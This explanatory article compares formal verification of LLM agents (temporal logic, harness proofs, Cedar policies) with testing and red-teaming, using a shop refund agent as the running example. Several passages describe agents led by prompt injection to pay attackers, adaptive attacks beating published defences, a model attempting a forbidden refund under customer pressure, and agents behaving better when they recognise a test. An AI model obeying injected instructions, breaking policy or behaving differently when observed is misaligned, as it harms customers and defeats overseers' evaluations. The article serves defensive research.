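# Specification inference and formal verification for LLM agents, compared with testing

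## Agents, specifications, and the difference between a test and a proof

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. Companies use such agents to write software, search records and deal with customers. Some of these actions are irreversible, so whoever deploys an agent wants reasons to trust it before it acts.

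In testing, a tester runs the agent on chosen cases and looks for failures. Red-teaming is a form of testing that deliberately searches for inputs or situations that make the agent misbehave. In formal verification, a verifier builds a mathematical model of the system, states a requirement in a formal language, and proves that every behaviour of the model meets the requirement. A failed test shows a failure of the real agent, but a passed test covers only one case, and judging how far a thousand passes support a general claim requires statistics. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of, but only within the mathematical model.

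A specification is a requirement written in a formal language. Most agents don't have one, only a prompt in English and perhaps a policy manual. Specification inference is the attempt to derive a specification automatically from documents, requests, code, recorded runs or human choices. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck.

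### The refund agent

A shop's customer-service agent might have four tools: `verify_identity`, `lookup_order`, `refund` and `send_email`. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends this message to the LLM along with the shop's instructions and a description of the tools. The LLM can only return text. If the text contains a tool call, such as `refund(1182, 40)` to refund 40 pounds on order 1182, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the LLM. This repeats until the LLM returns text without a tool call.

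So the LLM never moves the money itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the LLM's reply "a request, not a decision", and the harness decides whether the request goes through. Proof can therefore start with the harness. It is a normal program, and people have been proving things about normal programs for decades, whereas nobody knows how to write down everything a large neural network might do.

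A trace is the record of one run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for rules about agent behaviour, stores each step of a trace as a tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. Elkoussy and Perez look at traces because a final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. In their example, two runs of an agent give the same answer about a piece of code, but one searches the files first and the other answers from memory. Similarly, a refund agent can pay the right customer the right amount without checking who made the request.

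The shop wants four things of every trace:

1. The agent makes no refund before it has verified the customer's identity.
2. No refund exceeds the order's value.
3. Each order gets at most one refund.
4. Every email is truthful.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule of this kind using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one script, a customer demands that the refund go to a PayPal account instead and threatens to complain if refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its instructions but tried to make the PayPal refund anyway. This single run showed that the instruction did not guarantee the behaviour. If the agent had refused, the tester would have learned only that it followed the rule with this customer and this wording on this occasion.

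### The first rule as a formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic plus operators for order in time. Its best-known form describes runs that never end, which suits an operating system better than a conversation about a kettle. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the version for sequences that stop. In it, the first rule is

(¬refund) W verify

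The proposition "refund" is true at each position of the trace where the agent makes a refund, and "verify" is true at each position where a call to `verify_identity` succeeds. ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", and p W q holds if p is true at every position before some position where q is true, or if p stays true to the end. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, defines p W q as (□p) ∨ (p U q). Here □ means "always", ∨ means "or", and U is the strong "until", which requires q to be true at some position. The catalogue's formula for "S precedes P" has the same form, ¬P W S.

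One good trace is `lookup_order`, `verify_identity` (success), `refund`, `send_email`. "Verify" is true at position 2, and ¬refund holds at position 1, the only earlier position, because that call is an order lookup. The trace therefore satisfies the strong until, and so it also satisfies W.

Swapping the middle two calls gives the trace `lookup_order`, `refund`, `verify_identity` (success), `send_email`. "Verify" is first true at position 3, so ¬refund would have to hold at positions 1 and 2, but it fails at 2. W would also be satisfied if the trace contained no refund, but the refund at position 2 rules that out too. The formula is therefore false, even though the identity check later succeeds.

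The weak operator matters for a third kind of trace, in which the agent looks up the order, finds that the return window has closed, and emails the customer to say so. This trace contains no refund and no verification, so it satisfies the specification under W. It would violate the specification under U, which requires verification to happen eventually, even though the agent doesn't need to check identification to turn down a refund.

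The guarantee also depends on how the formula defines "verify". If the shop counted any call to `verify_identity` as verification, an agent could make the call, get "user not found", refund the money anyway, and still satisfy the formula. Kamath and colleagues prevent this in a similar rule for viewing orders, where the formula requires that the earlier identity lookup succeeded, that the customer it found owns the order, and that the order exists.

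### Amounts, counts and truth

The limit on amounts is □(refund(o, a) → a ≤ value(o)), which means that whenever the agent refunds amount a on order o, a is at most the order's value. Checking this rule requires arithmetic as well as reasoning about the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats such comparisons as arithmetic constraints. A program can evaluate each one at a single position of the trace, so the temporal part of the logic works as before. The order's value must come from a trustworthy source. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls before they run, takes its facts from the shop's own backend, so a note in the conversation claiming that the customer has already approved something does not affect the check.

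Of the four properties, "at most one refund per order" is harder to formalize than it looks. Specification Patterns has a formula for "at most two", which becomes ¬P W (P W □¬P) when reduced to one. The catalogue notes that this pattern counts *transitions* into states where P is true. Two refunds in adjacent positions count as one transition, so an agent that refunds the same order twice in a row passes. The shop needs □(refund(o) → ¬◦◇refund(o)) for every order o, where ◦ means "at the next position" and ◇ means "eventually". This formula forbids any later refund on an order that has already been refunded.

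The requirement that an agent send only truthful emails is easy to write as a formula, □(email → truthful), but no program can determine from an email and a trace whether "truthful" holds. For example, it is unclear whether "your refund is on its way" is truthful if the refund tool reported success but the bank hasn't moved the money, or whether an email is truthful if every sentence is accurate but it omits that the customer was owed more. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, starts from the premise that verification requires a specification and that fact-checking has no formal one. Professional fact-checkers grade claims on their own organizations' rating scales, and there is no agreed mapping between those scales.

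A verifier can check a substitute for honesty. Elkoussy and Perez use "grounding", which requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool's output. In the shop example, this check would catch an invented order number. But it would pass an email announcing a 40-pound refund that the payment system had refused, because the 40 appears in the order lookup, and it would flag a correct total that the agent had added up itself. A proof of grounding is possible and useful, but it doesn't show that the agent is honest.

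### From a formula to a guarantee

Properties are usually divided into safety and liveness, which Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They define a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. "No refund before verification" is a safety property, because once the money has gone, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every partial run can be extended into one that satisfies it. "The customer eventually gets an answer" is a standard example, since the agent might still reply however long it has delayed. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong until formula (¬refund) U verify requires both that no refund comes before verification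 (safety) and that verification eventually happens (liveness).

This distinction is slightly less sharp for finite traces, because a conversation that has ended without an answer has failed. While it is still running, no check can determine whether it will fail.

That difference determines what a runtime monitor can do. A runtime monitor is a program outside the LLM that checks each proposed tool call against the specification and may block it. For a formula over finite traces, the monitor can be a small machine with a fixed number of states. The first rule needs three states: nobody has been verified yet, somebody has been verified, and the rule has been broken. If a proposed refund would move the machine from the first state to the third, the harness refuses the call. When an answer is missing, there is no call to block, so Elkoussy and Perez check "eventually" rules after the run.

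Model checking takes place before the system serves any customers. It explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, and either returns a violation or reports that there is none. Suppose the harness keeps one bit, which starts at "unverified" and flips when an identity check succeeds, and refuses refunds until then. The LLM can choose any tool at any step. In the "unverified" state, order lookups, emails, failed identity checks and refused refund calls all leave the bit unchanged. Only a successful check flips it. No path therefore contains a refund before verification, and searching just two states covers conversations of every length. If the harness did not refuse early refunds, the search would produce a one-step counterexample in which the agent starts by calling `refund`.

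Checking amounts requires an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical formulas over numbers, strings and similar data. Suppose the harness allows refunds up to the price plus postage, but the rule allows them only up to the price. If asked for a refund that the harness allows and the rule forbids, the solver might return a price of 40, postage of 5 and a refund of 45. A result showing that no such values exist would prove that the harness never allows a refund the rule forbids.

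A checker is sound if everything it declares correct is correct in the model it checked. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the specification is right. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for LLM outputs, states that its guarantees are relative to the specification, "as for every verifier".

### Where a valid proof can miss reality

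Every result of this kind has the form "given assumptions A, the model M satisfies the property P", written M ⊨ P. For the refund agent, P is the formula, M consists of the harness, the tools and some stand-in for the LLM, and A includes assumptions such as "`verify_identity` succeeds only for the real customer" and "no refund can bypass the harness". Even if the proof is correct, the shop can still lose money, because P may not match the intent, M may not match the system, or A may be false.

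Mismatches between P and intent occur even in careful work. Under the τ-bench policy, the agent must confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code, before any task. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print for this rule covers only the order lookup tool and accepts only the email route. Alone, it would block a customer who had confirmed by name and zip code, and it would leave the other tools unguarded. Their refund formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", but the policy requires an *existing* gift card. They call this a faithful translation, which is true only if some other part of the system rejects cards that don't exist. When the formula is wrong, a sound checker provides what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

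M can also be wrong in more mundane ways. In a simple model, each tool call runs once and returns one result. Joshi reports that in real harnesses, calls can run in parallel and finish out of order, a retried reply can reuse the identifiers of the abandoned attempt, and a command can keep running after the harness has dropped the reply that started it. If the payment system makes a refund but the connection drops before the answer arrives, the agent may try again and refund the order twice, even though one refund per order is a theorem in the simple model. *LEANGUARD* prevents this by recording a reservation before the tool runs, so that nothing can repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. Most harnesses may not have this safeguard. Joshi checked a self-built harness against a 30-item checklist and found that 11 items held, 14 did not, and 5 went untested. This is only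 one harness, assessed by its own builder, but builders don't usually underrate their own work.

A includes the τ-bench policy's assumption that anyone who can supply a customer's email address is that customer. A thief who has the address can therefore pose as the customer without violating any formula in this section. Assumptions about how people and the world outside the tools behave are generally the hardest to check, because checking them requires a model of the world as well as of the software.

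A red team attacks the real system, so it can find one of these gaps without knowing which one it is exploiting. An attack that moves the money shows that a gap exists.

### Two ways to put the LLM into the model

M must represent the LLM somehow, but nobody can model-check the network's billions of parameters together with the harness. There are two common substitutes for the network.

The first assumes that the LLM may request any tool call at any step. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) represents all of the LLM's outputs as an "oracle trace", an arbitrary sequence of responses that also includes random numbers, clock times and the decisions of human counsellors. A theorem that holds for every such sequence holds whatever the LLM does, even if it is jailbroken, a customer is malicious, or the shop replaces it with a newer version. The two-state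 proof above was of this kind, and the rules on amounts and repeat refunds can have such a proof too if the harness enforces them.

The drawback is that an arbitrary chooser may do nothing useful, such as looking up the same order forever. A proof of this kind therefore can't show that the customer gets an answer, unless the harness itself sends one after some number of steps. It also can't show that the agent is sensible or polite, because all the good behaviour it guarantees comes from the program around the LLM.

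The second stand-in is a random process, which is closer to what an LLM is. Given the text so far, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, as *BEAVER* explains. Calculating this for every possible conversation is infeasible, so a common shortcut is to estimate a much smaller process from recorded traces. Dantas and colleagues describe a monitor called ProbGuard that learns a Markov chain (a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them) this way.

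Suppose we estimate from the shop's logs that at each step the agent answers the customer with probability 0.70, looks something up and continues with probability 0.28, and gives up with probability 0.02. The probability p that the customer eventually gets an answer satisfies p = 0.70 + 0.28p, so p is about 0.97. We could not calculate this if we modelled the agent as an arbitrary chooser, because that model assigns no probabilities to the agent's choices.

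But the number is only as good as the logs. In the chain, the next step depends only on the current state, while an LLM's next step depends on the whole conversation. The shop has to estimate the probabilities again whenever it changes the LLM or the prompt. The logs also come mostly from ordinary customers. If the agent refunds without verification in one conversation in ten thousand, that rate may be tolerable across honest shoppers, but an attacker who works out which conversation causes the refund can repeat it every day.

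## What testing and red-teaming can establish

If the refund agent skips the identity check in one conversation in ten thousand, a tester who tries a thousand random conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.9999^1000). Testers therefore also write difficult cases and collect them in benchmarks, ask people to attack the agent, and run programs that search for attacks. University groups and government institutes also test agents that other people built, so that buyers don't have to rely on the builder's claims.

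### Benchmarks for following a policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy. A second LLM plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one script, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent passes if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the figures she asked for.

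This grading works however the conversation goes, but it does not cover how the agent reached the outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still pass. The refund agent could likewise skip its identity check and pass.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. For example, the agent can't turn off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. Agents scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools. At the 2025 launch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks.

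Scores have risen since. In November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs of the airline tasks at 80.0%. OpenRouter routes requests to many LLM providers and uses these runs to compare the providers, so the table is a poor guide to which model is strongest. Sierra, the company behind the series, released harder banking tasks in March 2026 as part of *τ³-Bench*. For these, an agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks at launch, and only 40% when Sierra gave it the right documents. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark independently, has since measured a top score of 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

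### A benchmark for hidden instructions

In τ-bench, the only other party is the customer. But an agent also reads emails, reviews and web pages that strangers wrote, and a stranger can hide instructions in them. This is called prompt injection, and the customer may be honest and unaware of the attack.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such attacks work. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, divided among four settings. It pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 cases. In each case, one program checks whether the agent did the user's task and another whether the attacker succeeded. In 2024, the attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text.

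By 2026, many defences did much better than that on the original attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, and five kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero. The value of a near-zero result depends on how many cases were tested and where they came from.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the largest p that remains solves

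(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A thousand conversations without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure. At ten pence each, they would cost £300,000, which a bank might pay but a small shop would not.

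Existing benchmarks are much smaller than this. A perfect score on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks would bound the failure rate at 2.6%. A perfect score on a 2,000-case safety benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues would bound it at 0.15%, so a shop that handled 10,000 conversations a day still could not rule out 15 failures a day. None of the 16 agents tested on that benchmark scored above 60%.

The result is also consistent with a true rate of zero. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the shop then rewrites the prompt to fix the problem, it has a different agent, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

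The bound also covers only how often the agent fails, which can differ greatly from how much harm it does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose the refund agent gets an amount wrong once in a hundred conversations, and emails the whole customer list to a stranger once in a hundred thousand. A thousand tests would show about ten wrong amounts but would have a 99% chance of missing the leak, which does far more harm.

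The analysis so far treats the whole conversation as the unit. The same arithmetic also works for single steps, and statistical model checking applies the same kind of sampling to temporal formulas.

### Small errors over many steps

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, used this example when he launched a product that checks agents with formal logic. ITWeb quotes him as putting the result at about 35%.

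At the same error rate, a ten-step refund conversation has a 99% chance of finishing without an error. To have the same chance over 1,000 steps, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and a tester would need about 300,000 clean steps to demonstrate it. That is 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps each, the same number of runs the 3/n rule gives for a 1% failure rate per run.

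The calculation assumes that any error ruins the run, which is often too harsh. If an order lookup fails, the agent can usually try again, whereas a refund to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and τ-bench provides some evidence against that. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task independently had a 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all eight attempts only 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, because the agent was much more reliable at some tasks than at others.

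Clustering like this makes long runs without a failure more likely than the simple formula gives. It also means a tester can repeat the easy tasks thousands of times without learning anything about the hard ones, which an attacker will target.

### When the attacker adapts

The 3/n bound requires future conversations to come from the same distribution as the tests. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 goals, and a typical test run words them all in the same few ways. An agent that blocked every case would have an apparent bound of 0.5%, but that bound no longer applies if an attacker changes the wording. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many researchers kept using the fixed ones.

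Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how much difference this makes. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get around a model's restrictions), choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored its effect on the defended model and used the score to propose a better one. They also held an online competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

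The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the LLM should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates against these two defences were as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% for both under the adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the LLM itself to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

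Human attackers did even better than the automated search, succeeding 100% of the time on a selected subset of cases, compared with 69% for the search. The human figure counts a success by anyone in the group, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. But an online shop also faces many potential attackers, and only one of them needs to succeed.

Few shops are likely to face attackers with this much computing power, and Nasr and colleagues set out to break the defences rather than to estimate everyday risk. *AutoDojo* partly addresses both limitations by testing a much weaker attacker, which can't see inside the agent, isn't told which defence is running, and learns only whether each attempt worked. For a small number of rounds, an ordinary LLM reads the past attempts and their scores, suggests why some failed, and writes another. PIGuard, a detector built to catch injections,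 blocked all the fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, but this procedure got through 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, who also fed the detector's confidence scores back to their attack, succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard in a different set-up. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defence, and is hard to use without a description of the attacker.

Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, also worked against the adaptive ones. Ma and colleagues point out that such defences don't need to recognize an injection, but do need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do. They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the action open, for example by telling the agent to do whatever a document asks. Such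 an instruction provides very little to compare the agent's behaviour with.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) calls adaptive testing "limited in scope" for agents that browse the web. The attacker in that study gets up to ten rounds of queries against each defended agent, fewer than a real attacker trying to steal money might use.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an empirical evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" They contrast this with cryptography, where researchers define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computation. The harness proof for the refund agent is similarly general, because it holds whatever requests an attacker gets the LLM to make.

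### When the test differs from the shop

Even without attackers, a test can differ from real use. The customers in τ-bench are simulated by LLMs, which make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that these simulated customers had an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks, and a critical error rate of 12%. In their own telecom tasks, where the customer's tools limit what it can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. Customer errors may therefore explain some of the agent's apparent failures, and some of its successes may be due to luck.

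Sierra's voice tests show that scores depend heavily on test conditions. Text agents without extended reasoning complete about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents complete between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% when Sierra adds background noise, accents and interruptions. A misheard letter in a name or an email address can make the identity check fail, and then the rest of the conversation fails too. A shop that plans to use its agent on the phone therefore can't rely on text tests alone.

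The agent may also recognize the test. Simulated shops have tidy databases and customers who come straight to the point, and sometimes the clues are much more obvious. Pai and Xian (2026) had to remove account names such as "acct_victim" and "acct_mule" from *FraudBench*, a set of simulated frauds against a bank's customer-service agent, because the names revealed the answer. Language models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If an agent is more careful when it notices, it will behave better in tests than in a real shop.

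This could greatly weaken the 3/n bound. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only about 300 of 3,000 clean tests then show how it behaves when it believes the customer is real, so the bound on that behaviour is 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognizes every test, the results provide no evidence about that behaviour. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the agent recognizes, and neither τ-bench nor AgentDojo would reveal it, because both grade what the agent did and said to the user. More realistic tests and replays of real conversations help, but it is hard to show that a test is realistic enough. The harness proof avoids the problem because the harness refuses an early refund whether or not the LLM recognizes a test.

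### Failures that nobody specified

Testing has a large advantage over proof because a tester can start without a complete specification. Suppose a customer verifies her identity, falsely says that her kettle arrived broken, and gets one refund for the correct amount, followed by an accurate email. All four of the shop's rules hold, and no proof of them would reveal the problem because none of them mentions customers who lie. A red-teamer who got a 40-pound refund for a working kettle would report it immediately.

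*FraudBench* contains many cases like this. Pai and Xian, of the start-up LeanMCP, wrote each attack by hand and had an LLM play the caller. Four agents behaved safely in 49% to 65% of 107 cases. Pai and Xian ran each case only once, so each percentage is uncertain by about nine points either way. The agents' most common weaknesses included handling false claims by a bank's own customers and requests to move money for criminals.

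Some of the cases depend on the history of the conversation. For instance, a caller gives a slightly wrong recovery code and then immediately gives the right one. The second attempt would be fine by itself, but after the first it looks like guessing. The shop's first rule has the same gap, since a caller can satisfy it by trying several customers' email addresses until one works. Once a red team has found this gap, somebody can write a rule that limits the number of attempts, and a verifier can prove that the harness enforces it.

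A test also runs on the real system, or at least a running copy, so a tester can catch a double refund without having modelled the retry that causes it. The tester only has to drop some connections and check the bank balance.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Someone still has to judge whether the balance is wrong. The red-teamer with the free kettle recognized a failure because everyone knows that shops don't want to pay for working kettles. That shared knowledge is an unwritten specification. To count failures rather than collect anecdotes, testers have to write the specification down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines an agent's compliance as the share of tasks in which it breaks none of a set of constraints, such as not exposing personal data. The tester has to choose those constraints before measuring compliance.

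AgentDojo's constraints are short programs that check, for example, whether the money reached the attacker. *FraudBench* uses 334 requirements written in English, and an LLM judges whether the whole conversation meets them. English can express requirements that would be hard to program, such as that the agent must recognize the sign of fraud rather than merely stall, or must give the right reason when it passes a case to a human. But the judge is a language model with the same weaknesses as the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues found automated judges unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

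Judging one finished conversation is easier than writing a rule for all possible conversations, because the judge can see what happened, but people still make mistakes. Yao and colleagues designed every τ-bench task to have exactly one correct outcome, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. Yet Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, part of a university leaderboard for agents, lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults, including wrong answers, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the policy. The best accuracy on all 50 tasks is 58.8%. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that at least one agent reaches 83.1% on the other 26. The two figures may come from different agents, but the faulty tasks probably account for much of the gap, since an agent that follows the airline's policy exactly will fail a task whose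 answer key contradicts it.

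## Translating written rules into formal specifications

An LLM can quickly draft formulas from a shop's policy manual, but it is hard to check whether the formulas mean what the manual's writers meant.

### From a manual to formulas

Suppose the manual reads: "Always verify the customer's identity before a refund. Refunds over £100 need a manager's approval, except for faulty goods. Be friendly."

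A translator, whether a person or an LLM, first splits the text into separate rules and attaches each exception to the rule it limits. This is easy here, but in a long manual an exception may be twenty pages from its rule. At this stage the translator also drops rules that no program can check from a tool call, such as a requirement that the agent be friendly.

The translator then maps the remaining words to tools and arguments. "Refund" becomes a call to `refund`, and "verify" becomes a successful result from `verify_identity`. But "faulty" has no counterpart, since none of the agent's four tools reports whether a kettle works. The shop must choose whether to accept the customer's word, ask for a photograph or wait for the warehouse, and then build a tool that records the answer. "A manager's approval" also needs a tool, which only a manager can trigger. If the shop later adds a tool that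 issues store credit, somebody must decide whether store credit counts as a refund.

Once every word has a counterpart, the translator writes the formulas and software checks them. A parser rejects bad syntax, and a type checker rejects a comparison between an amount and a name. A solver can look for contradictions, which can arise only if the policy requires some action, because an agent can obey a policy that only forbids things by doing nothing. For example, if one rule requires a refund for all faulty goods and another forbids refunds on sale items, the solver can identify a faulty kettle bought in a sale as a case where the rules conflict.

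Last, a person compares the formulas with the manual. This is harder than it sounds, even for a single sentence.

### One sentence, two formulas

"Always verify the customer's identity before a refund" has at least two readings. A single successful check might cover the whole conversation, which gives the formula the shop has used so far. Call it Once:

Once = (¬refund) W verify

Or every refund might need a check of its own. Call that formula Each:

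Each = Once ∧ □(refund → ¬◦¬Once)

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬◦¬ means "at the next position, if there is one". Under Each, the verification requirement starts over after every refund, so the agent may not make another until it has verified the customer again.

The two formulas give different results on this trace: `verify_identity` (success), `refund(1182, 40)`, `refund(1190, 25)`. Once holds because a successful check comes before any refund. Each fails because the agent does not run a new check between the refunds at positions 2 and 3.

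The English wording fits both readings, since one check at the start does come before every refund. A shop would want Each if it worries about somebody else picking up a half-finished chat, or Once if it wants short conversations. Whoever wrote the manual quite possibly never thought about the difference.

Each is also easy to get wrong. A translator might write □(refund → ◦Once), which parses and looks simpler. But ◦ requires a next position to exist, so this formula rejects every trace that ends with a refund, including one where the agent verifies the customer, refunds her and stops.

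### Asking the user

nl2spec, a tool from 2023, has an LLM translate a sentence together with its parts. For the refund rule, it might show that it has translated "before a refund" as (¬refund) W verify. A user who disagrees can edit that fragment, and the LLM then produces the whole formula again. Correcting a fragment is easier than correcting a long formula, but the user still has to read temporal logic well enough to see that something is wrong.

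The alternative is to ask the user about specific cases. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that does this for program code. An LLM writes several candidate programs for one request. TiCoder then looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For example, if a user asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

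In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit the shop well. The manager could be asked, "A customer passes one identity check and gets refunds on two orders. Is that allowed?" The answer determines whether to use Once or Each, and the manager doesn't have to read either. The weakness is that the question only comes up if the candidates differ, so the manager wouldn't be asked if every draft used Once.

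### Drafts and critics

A generator–critic loop automates most of this work. One LLM drafts a specification, a critic lists its faults, and the LLM tries again. The critic may be a program, another LLM, or the same LLM with different instructions. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) uses separate prompts to extract the constraints from a request, translate them into a contract for a program, compare the contract with the request, and refine it. It freezes the contract before an LLM writes the code, so that later repairs can't make the contract easier to meet.

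In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) try to catch mistakes in a specification before the draft is finished. Their system first asks an LLM to write the top level and leave the details as named gaps. An SMT solver then checks whether any way of filling the gaps would make the draft agree with a known example. In one task, a bomb at row 1, column 1 is a valid answer for a grid with a single cell. A draft that counted rows from 0 would rule out this answer no matter how the LLM later defined the bomb's effect, so the solver can reject the draft before the LLM writes that definition.

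Expecto produced 1.20 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications as systems that wrote the whole specification at once. The tasks were programming problems, not agent policies, and the solver's check helps only when someone has supplied examples.

### Cedar and the medical-records agent

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, apply a generator–critic loop to the policy of a whole agent. They start from the agent's prompt, the descriptions of its tools and a policy document, and produce rules in Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon Web Services released as open source. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under a stated condition. The shop's identity rule might look like this:

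```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "refund" &&
  context.session.identity_verified == false
};
```

An ordinary program first uses the tool descriptions to build a schema, which lists the possible actions and the type of each piece of data. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's tools check the syntax, compare the rules with the schema, and look for rules that conflict or can never have an effect. If they find errors, Gemini 3 Pro gets up to three more attempts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the English, and a second call to the same model reviews the result.

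Cedar evaluates each request from the data that comes with it and keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can't express "until". The harness has to track the conversation and set `identity_verified` correctly. In the published rules, ordinary code determines whether the agent has restated the patient's identity, whether the user has confirmed a change, and whether the patient is still the same. Much of the temporal logic is therefore in code that Cedar's tools don't check. Mondl and colleagues list temporal rules as future work.

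Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which an agent reads and updates simulated medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules, using GPT-5.2 for the draft, and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the same policy into Cedar and replayed recorded runs through it. The runs came from agents that sent raw web requests, agents with purpose-built tools, and agents whose tools also enforced the 23 hand-coded rules. The adversarial tasks were designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy.

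| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that Cedar blocked | Blocked runs among those that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Original | Purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Original | Purpose-built tools with hand-written rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
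| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools with hand-written rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

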